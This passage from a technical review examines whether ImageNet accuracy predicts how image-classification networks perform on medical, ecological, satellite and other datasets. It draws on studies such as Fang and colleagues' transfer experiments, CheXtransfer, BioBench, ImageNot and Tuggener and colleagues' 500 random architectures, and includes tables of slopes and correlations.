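| Eye disease | 2,930 | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins | 22,582 | Macro F1 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 46,372 | AUC | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava | 17,118 | Accuracy | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Satellite | 21,600 | Accuracy | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement with the clinicians' grades beyond chance, and penalizes a prediction two grades off four times as much as one that is one grade off. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each class and averages the scores across classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the network gives a random malignant image a higher score than a random benign one.

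According to the fitted lines, a ten-point gain on ImageNet corresponds to a gain of 1.1 points on the camera traps, or about 170 more of the 15,215 test images classified correctly. On the eye-disease images, it corresponds to a rise in kappa of 0.001, which is negligible. Individual networks can fall below the lines. EfficientNet B4 scores exactly ten points higher than VGG-16 on ImageNet, but 2.4 points lower on the camera traps and slightly lower on eye disease, cassava and satellite images. It is ahead only on proteins and melanoma.

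### Failed transfer or a task at its ceiling

When accuracy on a dataset stays flat as ImageNet accuracy rises, the dataset may have little room for improvement. Fang and colleagues give the example of MNIST's handwritten digits, on which a mediocre ImageNet network already reaches 99%. Better networks can't improve much on that, so the flat result isn't evidence about whether ImageNet progress is useful. If other methods can still raise the score, though, the task has room for improvement and the newer architectures have failed to provide it.

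Kaggle contests show how much room there is for improvement, because many teams compete for the highest score. In the eye-disease contest, the winning entry reached a kappa of 0.936 on the private part of the test set. It combined several networks trained at different image sizes and used 88,702 extra images from an earlier contest, heavier data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and a different loss function.

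Fang and colleagues then gave three of their networks larger images, heavier augmentation and the extra data, and submitted them to Kaggle. ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet v2 both scored 0.896, and ResNet-152 scored 0.890. Their ImageNet accuracies are 76.1%, 80.4% and 78.3%, so the networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did no better on Kaggle. The changes to training raised the scores by at least 0.03 over the networks from the main experiment, and heavier augmentation alone raised them by about that much. An Inception-ResNet v2 from the winning team's ensemble scored 0.927 on its own, so the task had room for improvement even with an architecture that Fang and colleagues had tried.

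(In the main experiment the same networks scored about 0.92, but on images held back from the public training data. Kaggle's hidden test images gave lower scores, and the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

On the satellite images, by contrast, every network above 60% on ImageNet scores more than 98.5%, and most exceed 99%. With 5,400 test images, a score of 99% is accurate to about 0.3 points either way, so much of the 0.6-point spread among the 14 stronger networks could be chance. The slope of zero is unsurprising because the networks have nearly solved the task.

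Cassava falls in between. The winner of that contest reported accuracies of 89.5% for EfficientNet B4, 89.4% for a MobileNet and 88.8% for a vision transformer on the private test images, and 91.3% for an ensemble of them. The networks perform almost identically, and combining them adds only about two points. No one knows how much of the remaining error comes from doubtful labels.

### The narrow range of accuracies

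The 14 networks in the slope calculation span less than 12 points on ImageNet. A narrow range lowers any correlation, so the low values of r might say little about transfer. A formula shows how much this matters. If b is the slope, s the standard deviation of the ImageNet accuracies and e the typical scatter around the line, then

r = b·s / √(b²s² + e²).

Among these networks, the standard deviation of ImageNet accuracy, s, is 3.9 points. In the 2018 study, the slope for fine-tuning on web-collected datasets was about 0.5. If that slope held on cassava, where the scatter is 0.8 points, the correlation r would be 0.93 despite the narrow range of ImageNet accuracy, but it is 0.12. On the camera traps, where the scatter is 2.6 points, r would be 0.60, but it is 0.17.

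The range makes the estimate of the slope less certain but does not push it towards zero. The next table gives 95% intervals calculated from the published scores. It also gives the slope after adding the two networks just below the 70% cut-off, ShuffleNetV2 (69.4%) and MobileNetV3 (67.7%).

| Dataset | Slope, 14 networks | 95% interval | Slope, 16 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | 0.11 | −0.29 to 0.51 | 0.34 |
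| Eye disease | 0.01 | −0.07 to 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Proteins | 0.29 | −0.38 to 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Melanoma | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Cassava | 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Satellite | 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.03 | 0.00 |

The objection is therefore reasonable for two datasets. The camera-trap data are consistent with a slope of 0.5, and two small networks designed for phones are enough to triple the estimate. The protein slope is even less certain. It falls to 0.12 without the three vision transformers, which scored between 58 and 61, while every convolutional network in the group scored at least 67. For eye disease, melanoma and cassava, the intervals exclude anything close to 0.5.

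When accuracy is near 100%, a very small slope in percentage points can still reflect real progress. On the satellite images, a slope of 0.03 would be roughly half the ImageNet gain when both are measured in log odds. The interval for that dataset is narrow only because its scores are close to 100%. On cassava, where accuracy is about 88%, even the top of the interval corresponds to only a quarter of the ImageNet gain in log odds.

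The 2018 study also had a narrow range, about nine points, and still found a correlation of 0.96 after fine-tuning, partly because it averaged over 12 datasets. When the six application datasets are put on a common scale and averaged in the same way, the correlation among the 14 networks is only 0.28. Another difference is that the 2018 networks shared an ImageNet training recipe, while the checkpoints that Fang and colleagues downloaded did not. However, fine-tuning undid most of the harm from unequal recipes in the 2018 study.

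### What sets these datasets apart

Fang and colleagues considered simpler explanations for the difference from the earlier results. The application datasets have 2 to 28 classes, but CIFAR-10 has only ten, and accuracy on it correlated strongly with ImageNet accuracy under their own procedure. This result also makes it unlikely that their fine-tuning method hid a trend. Easy datasets are an unlikely explanation too, since CIFAR-10 is easy for these networks. The training sets are about as large as those in the 2018 study, so their size probably doesn't explain the difference. The number of parameters in a network might have been the real cause of good results, but it was not a good predictor either.

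Their own explanation is that the images come from a different source. A test set collected from the web by definition contains the kinds of images people post online, so a large enough network trained on enough web data can learn it. Images from a microscope or a retinal camera may fall outside that range, however much web data a network is trained on.

To support this, they measured how far each dataset is from ImageNet using the Fréchet inception distance. The method passes two sets of images through an Inception network, fits a many-dimensional bell curve to the features of each set, and computes the distance between the two curves. The distances range from 152 to 231 for the application datasets and from 40 to 183 for the 12 web-collected ones.

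On average the application datasets are clearly further from ImageNet, but distance does not explain the individual results. The aircraft photographs from the 2018 study, at a distance of 183, are further from ImageNet than the satellite, camera-trap and cassava images. The protein images are the furthest and have the steepest slope. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the distance is only a proxy. Their experiment used six datasets that also differ from the web-collected ones in subject, labels and scoring, so it is better evidence that the two groups differ than it is for any one cause.

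The choice of metric can also change the result. On the melanoma images, accuracy rises more clearly with ImageNet performance than AUC does. The contest used AUC because only 8.8% of the images are malignant, so a program that called every lesion benign would be 91.2% accurate.

Fang and colleagues compared two predictors of how 19 networks would rank on each application dataset: their ImageNet accuracy and their average score on the other five datasets. The average was the better predictor on camera traps (Spearman's rho of 0.93, against 0.58 for ImageNet), eye disease (0.70 against 0.30) and cassava (0.74 against 0.52). The two were nearly equal on proteins and melanoma, and ImageNet was slightly better on the satellite images. Some networks are evidently better suited to this kind of work in a way that ImageNet accuracy does not capture, even though the six tasks look very different.

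### Augmentation and other training data

A method can raise ImageNet accuracy without raising it on other datasets. Fang and colleagues compared three ResNet-50s that differed only in the augmentation used during ImageNet training. AugMix raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 77.5%, but camera-trap accuracy fell from 72.0% to 71.6%. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions, raised ImageNet accuracy to 78.8% and camera-trap accuracy to 72.9%. Camera-trap accuracy reached 73.6% when they started from the ordinary ImageNet weights and used RandAugment during fine-tuning instead.

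That last gain of 1.6 points is more than the fitted line predicts for a ten-point gain on ImageNet. But the same ordinary ResNet-50 scored 74.0% in the main experiment, two points higher than in this one, so details of the training set-up matter as much as the augmentation. The evidence from the eye-disease contest is stronger because the gain was large and the test images were hidden.

Changing the pretraining data had larger effects. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned six CLIP networks on the same datasets. The table compares networks with the same design but different starting weights. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

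| Network | ImageNet | Camera traps | Eye disease | Proteins | Melanoma | Cassava | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 74.0 | 92.2 | 67.2 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 99.2 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 73.3 | 74.5 | 91.4 | 70.5 | 93.5 | 87.9 | 98.8 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 78.7 | 72.1 | 92.6 | 58.5 | 96.0 | 86.6 | 99.3 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 80.2 | 77.8 | 92.1 | 63.7 | 96.2 | 87.8 | 99.2 |
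| Best of the 19 ImageNet networks | | 78.5 | 93.0 | 70.2 | 96.3 | 89.0 | 99.3 |
| Largest CLIP network | 85.4 | 83.2 | 93.4 | 71.3 | 97.4 | 89.2 | 99.5 |

CLIP's weights helped both designs on the camera trap, protein and cassava datasets, and hurt both on the eye disease dataset. The largest CLIP network beat all 19 ImageNet networks on all six datasets, but it also takes larger images. A version that takes images of ordinary size still beat them on four of the six.

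Across the six CLIP networks, the slope of accuracy against ImageNet accuracy is 0.80 on the camera traps and 0.17 on eye disease, compared with 0.11 and 0.01 for the ImageNet networks. The CLIP slopes are rough estimates because they come from only six networks, which also differ in size and design. Still, the results fit a narrower claim than "ImageNet progress does not transfer". New architectures trained on the same 1.28 million images improved accuracy little on these tasks, while larger networks trained on far more data improved it considerably on some of them. This partly contradicts the conjecture that scaling up on web data may not help with images from other sources.

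### Medical images

Earlier work had already raised doubts about medical images. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) compared standard ImageNet networks with much smaller ones of their own design, called CBR, which stack four or five simple convolutional layers. The tasks were to detect diabetic retinopathy that needs a specialist and to recognise five conditions on chest X-rays. The researchers trained every network both from scratch and from ImageNet weights.

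They reasoned that diagnosis differs from naming objects. A retinal photograph has no main subject, and the signs of disease may be small red dots. Medical tasks also have few classes, while ImageNet networks keep many of their parameters in the upper layers to separate 1,000 classes. The table gives their retina results as AUC in per cent and the ImageNet results as top-5 accuracy.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet top-5 | AUC, from scratch | AUC, fine-tuned |
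|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 92.0 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| Inception v3 | 22.9 | 93.9 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 | 77.5 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 | 75.1 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 | 73.5 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| CBR-Small | 2.1 | 67.6 | 95.7 | 95.8 |

In Raghu and colleagues' results, ImageNet accuracy correlates strongly with AUC on medical images after fine-tuning (r = 0.96), although they concluded that ImageNet performance does not predict medical performance. The correlation is high because the two standard networks lead on both measures. The slope is tiny, at 0.04 points of AUC per point of top-5 accuracy, but it may understate the benefit because AUC is close to its maximum. The share of wrongly ordered pairs of images falls by about a fifth, from 4.2% for the smallest networks to 3.3% for the standard ones. The study has only six networks, which form two clusters,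 so it can't settle how strong the relation is.

There was no such order on the chest X-rays. The best small network scored 81.5 on one condition, against 79.5 for ResNet-50 (both trained from scratch), and roughly matched it on others.

Starting from ImageNet weights helped little on either task when there was plenty of data. With only 5,000 retinal images, it raised ResNet-50 from 92.2 to 94.6 but improved the small networks by at most 0.3 points. *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, by another group, attributes the weak benefit to the mismatch between natural and medical images. Raghu and colleagues emphasize network size more. They found that large networks change little during training, even from random starting weights, and reuse ImageNet features mainly in the lowest layers.

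*CheXtransfer* (Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2021) found almost no correlation between the ImageNet accuracy of 16 ImageNet architectures and their performance on chest X-rays. It trained them on 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. Spearman's rho between ImageNet accuracy and average AUC was 0.08 for models trained from scratch and 0.06 for models that started from ImageNet weights. The 2018 study had found correlations of 0.59 and 0.97 in these two settings on datasets collected from the web.

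With ImageNet weights, however, all 16 networks score between 0.853 and 0.866, and each score is uncertain by more than 0.01. A ranking of such similar scores is mostly noise, so it is unlikely to agree with any other ranking. The scores from training from scratch are more informative because they differ significantly, from 0.814 for MobileNetV2 to 0.866 for Inception v3. ImageNet accuracy did not predict those scores either.

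Ke and colleagues found that the networks that did worst relative to their ImageNet accuracy, such as EfficientNet, MobileNet and MNASNet, came at least partly from automated searches that optimised ImageNet performance. They suggest that the search overfitted to natural images. This is plausible for training from scratch, but an EfficientNet has the highest score when networks start from ImageNet weights. They also trained every network with one learning rate for three passes through the data, so the settings may not have suited some designs. The later study largely avoids this problem by using 60 combinations of settings.

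Ke and colleagues disagree with Raghu and colleagues about the value of pretraining. Ke and colleagues found that it helped 12 of their 16 networks, though not ResNet-50 or Inception v3, the two standard networks in the 2019 study by Raghu and colleagues. The average gain in AUC was 0.016, and smaller networks gained more. As with the cars and aircraft in the 2018 study, the usefulness of the pretrained weights did not match that of the ImageNet ranking, since here the weights helped even though the ranking was useless.

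Recent work mostly repeats this pattern with newer networks:

- *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Disease Classification* (2026) reports 92.3% on chest X-rays for ConvNeXt-Tiny, and 91.5% to 92.0% for ResNet-50, several DenseNets and a vision transformer. ConvNeXt-Tiny leads ResNet-50 by 6.4 points on ImageNet and by less than a point here.
- *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) finds that ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 match or beat much deeper networks. On its hardest task, detecting a collapsed lung, AUC ranged from 0.77 for a standard ResNet-50 to 0.87 for a pretrained one and for a DenseNet-201 trained from scratch, so a different design gained as much as pretrained weights did.
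- Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, tested three sizes of DINOv3 on scans, X-rays, endoscopy and pathology slides, mostly with frozen features. Although the network had learned only from natural images, it beat specialised medical networks on several tasks. Larger versions were not reliably better, and the features were poor for whole pathology slides, electron microscopy and PET scans.

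Liu and colleagues varied network size and did not compare ImageNet scores, so their study is only indirect evidence on the question. It shows that a network can be a strong starting point for medical images even if making it larger helps little.

Predicting which network will do best on a medical task is hard by other methods too. Researchers have devised quick scores that estimate this without full fine-tuning, but have validated them mainly on natural images. According to *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026), earlier studies found that these scores do poorly on medical images, although one of those studies ranked the networks by balanced accuracy, which the scores had not been designed to predict. In some cases, the choice of pretrained starting point also makes little difference. *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024)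 reports two medical datasets on which the best and worst starting points differ in AUC by only 0.004 and 0.007.

Training on specialised data can also improve accuracy. In *BioLoom*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a CLIP-like network on 52.4 million image–text pairs from scientific articles. Without retraining, it averaged 56.8% accuracy on 67 biomedical tasks, compared with 48.8% for an earlier biomedical network.

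### Nine tasks from ecology

The newest large comparison, *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025), covers nine ecology tasks with 3.1 million images, including pressed plants, fungi, plankton under the microscope, camera-trap pictures and drone videos of animal behaviour. The tasks include identifying species, animal behaviours, fish traits and individual beluga whales. Stevens kept the weights of 46 pretrained vision transformers and similar networks fixed, fitted a simple classifier for each task and scored most tasks by macro F1.

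Across the 46 checkpoints, ImageNet accuracy explains 34% of the variation in the average ecology score (95% interval: 20% to 58%). Spearman's rho is 0.55 overall and 0.42 among checkpoints above 75% on ImageNet. The interval for the second figure, 0.15 to 0.65, includes 0.55, so it is compatible with no drop. A narrower range of accuracies would also lower rho by itself.

The paper's ranking results are also inconsistent. Stevens writes in one passage that rho falls from 0.82 to 0.55 above the 75% threshold, and in others that it is 0.55 overall and 0.42 above the threshold. Stevens also reports in the introduction that rho falls below 0.25 on three tasks, but the three described there differ from those in the accompanying plot.

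Stevens also uses ½(1 − rho) to convert rho into the chance that the network with the higher ImageNet accuracy in a pair does worse on ecology. This gives 22% overall and about 30% above the threshold. The formula is exact for Kendall's tau, because tau is 1 − 2D when a share D of pairs is in opposite orders.

The formula does not hold for Spearman's rho. The invented dataset C from the beginning has a rho of 0.5, for which the formula gives 25%, but one of its three pairs (33%) is in the wrong order. If ImageNet and ecology scores follow a joint bell curve, a rho of 0.55 corresponds to about 31% of pairs in the wrong order, and 0.42 to about 36%. Stevens's 30% is therefore probably too low, and the case against ImageNet as a guide to ranking is probably slightly stronger than the paper suggests.

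Two of the networks illustrate why the mismatch occurs. AIMv2, a large general-purpose network, scores 86.7% on ImageNet. BioCLIP 2, which was trained on pictures of organisms, scores 80.0% but has a higher ecology average than AIMv2.

| Task | AIMv2 | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed plants, species | 48.3 | 73.1 |
| Fungi, species | 34.4 | 51.0 |
| Living plants, species | 36.7 | 53.8 |
| Fish, traits | 59.2 | 71.8 |
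| Camera traps, species | 20.5 | 24.7 |
| Drone video, behaviour | 58.9 | 48.0 |
| Web video, behaviour | 68.8 | 46.4 |
| Beluga whales, individuals | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Plankton, species | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Average | 36.9 | 41.7 |

BioCLIP 2 does far better on most tasks that involve telling species apart, and far worse on behaviour, where knowing the species helps little. This comparison is about training data, and the two networks also differ in size and image resolution, so it provides little evidence about whether an architecture that does better on ImageNet would also do better in ecology.

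The share of variation explained also depends on which checkpoints are included. In the paper's table of the best checkpoint from each of 11 families, ImageNet accuracy explains about 81% of the variation in the ecology average, because the table includes several networks that score low on both. The 34% figure also covers the other 35 checkpoints.

Two of the nine tasks hardly distinguish between networks. On plankton, the best checkpoints of the 11 families score between 2.1 and 4.2, and random guessing scores 2.1. On beluga whales, they score between 1.7 and 9.2, while the best published method scores 66.5. These tasks change the average only a little, but model rankings on them are close to meaningless. The whale task is also one of the three Stevens uses to show that ImageNet stops predicting the order of models.

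Stevens acknowledges that using frozen features is a further limitation. On the camera-trap task, the best frozen network scores 30.5, less than half the best published result of 66.7. Fine-tuning can change features that suit ImageNet but not the task. The ecology results therefore apply to people who use a downloaded network unchanged. The six datasets of Fang and colleagues are a better guide for people who retrain the whole network.

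## Training the same architectures from scratch on other data

Most networks in the previous section started from pretrained weights, so their scores depended on both those weights and their design. When researchers train each architecture from scratch on a new dataset and test it on held-out images from that dataset, ImageNet influences the results only because the field kept designs that did well on it.

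Two large studies trained the same architectures from scratch on ImageNet and on other data, and they reached almost opposite conclusions. In one, well-known architectures ranked in exactly the same order on a very different dataset as on ImageNet. The other used hundreds of randomly generated architectures, and on some datasets those that did well on ImageNet tended to do badly.

### A dataset unlike ImageNet except in size

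In *ImageNot* (2024, revised December 2025), Salaudeen and Hardt asked whether the field would have picked the same architectures if it had spent the 2010s competing on a different benchmark. They built a dataset the size of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, and made it as different as they could in other ways. None of its classes is in ImageNet, and no human checked whether the images matched their labels.

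The pictures come from LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion web images with captions. Salaudeen and Hardt listed every WordNet noun that occurs in the captions, then removed ImageNet's classes, nouns with too few pictures and nouns that a filter flagged as unsafe. They also made sure that no class contained another, and dropped captions that mentioned several classes. They used RoBERTa, a language model, to measure how close each remaining caption was to the dictionary definition of its class. They kept the 1,000 classes whose captions fitted best and the best-fitting pictures for each.

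The method resembles LAIONet's, but LAIONet kept ImageNet's classes and was used only to test networks already trained on ImageNet. RoBERTa processes only text, so it could not favour pictures that look like ImageNet's. Still, ImageNot is not completely separate from ImageNet. LAION-5B had already been filtered with CLIP to remove pictures that did not match their captions. ImageNot and ImageNet also share 23% of their parent categories in WordNet, so some of their classes are closely related.

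The architectures needed some tuning to train well on ImageNot, and an experimenter who knows the ImageNet ranking could keep adjusting a network's settings until it ranks where they expect. To prevent this, Salaudeen and Hardt fixed their rules beforehand. They tuned only the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay, and gave every network the same candidate values and number of runs. They could add candidate values only if a network failed to train at all. These rules left out data augmentation, label smoothing and other standard aids, so some networks probably scored below their best.

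### The same order, and gains on several scales

The revised version of the ImageNot paper compares nine architectures, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, and they rank in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. The 2024 version compared six: AlexNet, VGG-19, DenseNet-161, ResNet-152, ConvNeXt-L and EfficientNetV2-L. ImageNot has 100 test images per class, or 100,000 in all, so the choice of test images can shift a score by only about 0.3 points.

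Salaudeen and Hardt also compared the size of the gains by dividing each network's accuracy by AlexNet's on the same dataset and plotting the ImageNot ratios against the ImageNet ratios. The fitted line has a slope of 1.01, with r = 0.99. Dividing by a constant doesn't change r, so the raw accuracies are just as closely correlated, but it does change the slope. AlexNet's accuracy is about 40% on ImageNot and 57% on ImageNet, so the slope for raw accuracy is about 1.01 × 40/57 = 0.71. A one-point gain on ImageNet therefore goes with a gain of about 0.71 points on ImageNot.

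The table gives several measures of the gain from the weakest to the strongest network. The accuracies are the paper's rounded figures, and the other rows are calculated from them. In the paper, the networks were also trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

| | ImageNet | ImageNot | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest network | 57% | 40% | 89% |
| Strongest network | 85% | 60% | 95% |
| Gain in percentage points | 28 | 20 | 6 |
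| Strongest accuracy divided by weakest | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.07 |
| Share of errors removed | 65% | 33% | 55% |
| Gain in log odds | 1.45 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on ImageNet corresponded to a gain of about 0.7 points on ImageNot. Measured as a ratio of accuracies, the gain on ImageNot was as large as the gain on ImageNet. In log odds, it was a little over half as large, about the same share as on CIFAR-10. The ratio makes it look as if there was almost no progress on CIFAR-10, because no network can improve on 89% accuracy by a factor of 1.5. The networks rank in the same order on all of these scales, so the ranking result doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

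One good reason to prefer the ratio for ImageNot is that the effect of wrong labels can cancel out. The labels come from captions that nobody checked, and many must be wrong. Suppose a share q of the test images have wrong labels that no network predicts. A network that would score a on correct labels then scores (1 − q) × a. The factor 1 − q is the same for every network, so it cancels when one accuracy is divided by another. With q = 0.3, accuracies of 57% and 85% become 39.9% and 59.5%, almost exactly the range on ImageNot. If this is what happened, the architectures' progress carried over in full, and no network could have gained the missing points.

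The same accuracies could also arise if most labels were right and the pictures were harder. In that case log odds would be the fairer scale, and only about half of the progress would have carried over. To find out, someone would have to relabel a sample of the test images by hand. That isn't easy for outsiders, because Salaudeen and Hardt released only the class names and the code for rebuilding the dataset. They withheld the images and their web addresses because another researcher had found child abuse material in LAION-5B.

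The match in ratios is also less certain than the match in order. In the 2024 version, the best network reached only about 50% accuracy on ImageNot, and raw accuracy there rose by 0.46 points for each point gained on ImageNet. Those figures imply that AlexNet scored about 37%, so the best network's accuracy was about 1.35 times AlexNet's. The order of the networks was the same in both versions.

Salaudeen and Hardt then fine-tuned the networks on CIFAR-10, starting from ImageNot weights. The networks again ranked in the same order, apart from differences within the margin of error. When they retrained only the last layer, networks that were better on ImageNot still tended to do better, but the results were noisier than with ImageNet weights.

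### Five hundred random architectures

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, drew 500 networks at random from AnyNetX instead of using well-known designs. AnyNetX is a broad family of convolutional networks that covers the basic layouts of AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. Each network has four stages, and each stage has its own number of blocks (up to 16), width (up to 1,024 channels) and two settings for the inside of its blocks, so 16 numbers describe a network. The researchers kept only networks that need 360 to 400 million operations per image, about a thirtieth of what ResNet-152 needs. The networks therefore differ mainly in how they divide a similar amount of computation, for example by having more layers or wider ones.

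They trained all 500 from scratch on ImageNet and on eight other datasets, using one basic recipe. The table gives Spearman's rho between the networks' errors on ImageNet and on each dataset. The last column replaces ImageNet with a cut-down version with roughly as many classes as the other dataset.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Rho with ImageNet | Rho with cut-down ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
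| Insects (museum beetles) | 63,000 | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 10,000 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| MLC2008 (coral reefs) | 43,000 | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Concrete (cracks) | 40,000 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural (scenes) | 25,000 | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Powerline (power lines or none) | 8,000 | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

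With 500 networks, chance rarely moves rho more than 0.09 from zero, so the negative correlations for Natural and Powerline are real. The Concrete result is weak evidence either way, because every network's error there was below half a percentage point. Tuggener and colleagues conclude that for Powerline, Natural and CIFAR-10, searching for architectures on ImageNet is worse than picking them at random. That overstates the CIFAR-10 result, because a rho of −0.10 is close to no correlation.

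Depth and width explain much of the pattern. On ImageNet, the best networks had at least ten blocks in total, and wider networks did better. On Powerline, Natural and CIFAR-100, error rose with depth, and the best networks had fewer than ten blocks. Wider networks also did better on CIFAR-100, which fits its moderate correlation with ImageNet, but width made no significant difference on Powerline or Natural.

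Tuggener and colleagues rule out overfitting as the reason the deep networks did worse on the small datasets, because these networks also made more mistakes on the training images. Those mistakes suggest another weakness in the comparison, since some of the deep networks may have needed different settings to learn the training images. Tuggener and colleagues trained the five best and five worst networks on Powerline and Natural for five times as long, and the order barely changed. But unlike Salaudeen and Hardt, they did not tune the learning rate for each network. When they started from ImageNet weights instead, errors on both datasets fell drastically and the correlations with ImageNet rose. Some of the negative correlation therefore probably reflects how hard it is to train deep networks from scratch on a few thousand pictures.

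### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used CIFAR-10 but got different results on it. Among the landmark architectures, CIFAR-10 accuracy closely followed ImageNet accuracy, with an adjusted R² of 0.93 for six networks, and the only networks that changed rank were within each other's margin of error. Among the 500 random architectures, accuracy on the two datasets was almost unrelated. Both studies used the same CIFAR-10 pictures and classes, so the difference must come from the networks or from how the researchers trained them.

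Poor training is unlikely to explain the low correlation with ImageNet. The random networks' errors on CIFAR-10 were initially high, at 18% to 40%. Tuggener and colleagues tried training them for 200 passes through the data instead of 30, and separately gave them a first layer designed for small images. Each change brought the best error below 10% and slightly lowered the correlation.

The remaining difference is the choice of networks. ImageNet accuracy rises by 28 points from AlexNet to EfficientNetV2-L, and the later designs combine many improvements, including more computation. These are likely to help on most datasets with enough images. The random networks have equal budgets, and their accuracies are much closer together. With the better training, half of them had CIFAR-10 errors between 11.5% and 15.5%.

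Small differences between networks make a ranking unreliable only if random variation in training is about as large. Tuggener and colleagues measured this variation by training two of their architectures 250 times each on CIFAR-10. One usually had an error near 11.9% and the other near 14.5%, and the two sets of results hardly overlapped. So the differences between the randomly sampled networks come mostly from their design. Random noise could only pull a correlation towards zero, so it can't explain the correlation of −0.44 on Powerline.

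Studies of neural architecture search, in which a program looks for good designs automatically, also test how much the range of networks matters. For *NATS-Bench* (2020), Dong, Liu and colleagues trained every member of two families of small networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a miniature ImageNet with 120 classes and pictures 16 pixels wide. One family has 15,625 ways of wiring a network's building block, and the other has 32,768 ways of setting the widths of its layers. Across all the networks, the rankings on the three datasets broadly agree, but the rank correlation drops sharply among the best performers. *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?* (2023) also finds high correlations between datasets for the wiring family, with the miniature ImageNet agreeing least with the other two. One of the permitted operations deletes a connection, so this family includes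 some very bad networks, which perform badly on every dataset.

An architecture that is much better on ImageNet will usually be better on a new dataset too, but the best of several good architectures will often differ between the two. This explains a weak correlation among the random networks, but not the negative correlations. The number of classes is the best candidate for explaining those.

To test the effect of the number of classes, Tuggener and colleagues made versions of ImageNet with 100, 10, 5 and 2 randomly chosen classes and trained all 500 networks on each. The ranking on 100 classes was almost the same as on the full 1,000, but the ranking on two classes was practically unrelated to it. All the versions used ImageNet's images and labels, so neither the source of the images nor the labelling can explain the difference. When the team compared each dataset with the version of ImageNet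 closest to it in number of classes, the average correlation rose from 0.19 to about 0.5 and all the negative values became positive, as the last column of the table shows.

Removing classes also removes pictures. To separate the two effects, the team built another version that kept all 1,000 classes but only ten pictures of each. It has about as many pictures as the ten-class version, but it agreed with CIFAR-10, Natural and Powerline only slightly better than full ImageNet did, while the ten-class version agreed much better with all three. The number of classes therefore mattered more than the number of pictures.

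With few classes to tell apart, shallow networks did better under this recipe. The correlation between error and depth is 0.43 on the two-class version of ImageNet and 0.51 on the five-class version, compared with −0.21 on full ImageNet. The two-class result could be noisy, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a two-class test would have 100 images and each would change the error by one percentage point. But noise would have weakened the relation with depth and could not have reversed it.

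ImageNot has about a million pictures and, like ImageNet, 1,000 classes. The number of classes mattered most in these experiments, so the architectures were less likely to change rank on ImageNot than on a dataset with two or six classes, however strange ImageNot's pictures are. The result shows that the order of the landmark architectures doesn't depend on ImageNet's particular classes or on careful labelling. It is much weaker evidence about tasks with a handful of classes, which include most of the application datasets in the previous section.

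The source of the pictures seems to matter less for architectures than it did for pretrained weights. ImageNot's pictures come from the web, like ImageNet's, which might have helped preserve the order of the architectures. But in the other study, the results that agreed best with ImageNet's came from pictures of beetles in the collection of London's Natural History Museum. Results on the coral and skin-lesion pictures also agreed with ImageNet's better than those on CIFAR-10, which contains everyday objects from the web.

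Ke and colleagues trained 16 standard architectures from scratch on a large chest X-ray dataset, and ImageNet accuracy did not predict how they ranked. Parameter count predicted the X-ray scores much better (rho = 0.79), mainly because some architecture families beat others. Within a family, size hardly mattered, and ResNet-101 led the far smaller ResNet-18 by only 0.005 in AUC. The X-ray task has just 14 labels, which is consistent with the explanation based on the number of classes. The 16 networks also cover a narrower range of ImageNet accuracy than those in *ImageNot*, because none is as weak as AlexNet.

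In 2018, Kornblith and colleagues found a strong correlation for networks trained from scratch only on the larger datasets. This fits both explanations, because those datasets had more pictures and more classes than most of the ones Tuggener and colleagues used. Training the architectures on a million microscope or satellite pictures in hundreds of classes would help separate the remaining possibilities, since such a dataset would match ImageNet in size and number of classes but not in the source of its pictures.

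### Networks small enough for a phone

In the most recent from-scratch comparison, *Beyond ImageNet*, Zhang, Ding and Liu (2025) trained 11 small networks designed for mobile devices on seven datasets, using 100 passes through the data and nearly the same settings for each network. They scaled almost all the networks to about 2.5 million parameters. They conclude that ImageNet accuracy does not reliably predict accuracy on medical images or on tasks that require fine distinctions.

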